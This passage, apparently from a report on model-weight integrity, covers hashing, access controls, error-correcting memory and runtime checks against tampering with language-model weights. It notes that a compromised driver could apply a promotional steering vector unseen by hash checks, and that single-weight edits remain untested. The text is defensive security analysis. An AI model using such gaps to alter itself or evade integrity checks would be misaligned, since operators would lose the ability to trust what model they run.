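Preventing edits mostly takes ordinary computer security. A company can give its servers read-only access to the master copy of a model and require a second person to approve any replacement. It can also keep the recorded hashes where the people who can change the weights can't change them, because otherwise an employee who edits the file could record a new hash to match.

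A check when the model starts doesn't detect later changes to the weights in memory. To cover these, the operator can recompute the hash of the loaded weights from time to time, or reload the model from the protected file. Error-correcting memory guards against changes caused by faults. A common type stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, so it can correct one flipped bit and detect two. It can miss three or more flips in the same group. Error-correcting memory doesn't stop a program with write access from changing the weights, because the hardware calculates new check bits for whatever the program writes.

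The software around the weights needs protection as well. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that a compromised driver or code library can affect a model, but current checks cover only the model file. Someone who controls that software could apply a promotional steering vector to every answer without changing the hash of the weights.

### Tests on single-weight edits

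Comparing hashes will reveal a single-weight edit, because any changed bit changes the hash. There is no direct evidence on whether the other methods work against such an edit. Youssef and colleagues used edits that alter whole matrices, while Shone and Dunlap, Fierro and Roger, and Goworek and colleagues used models that had undergone further training. None of them reports a test on an edit to one weight.

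In the closest experiment, the researcher repaired OLMo-1B after it lost its super weight, but already knew which weight was damaged and used the undamaged model as a guide.
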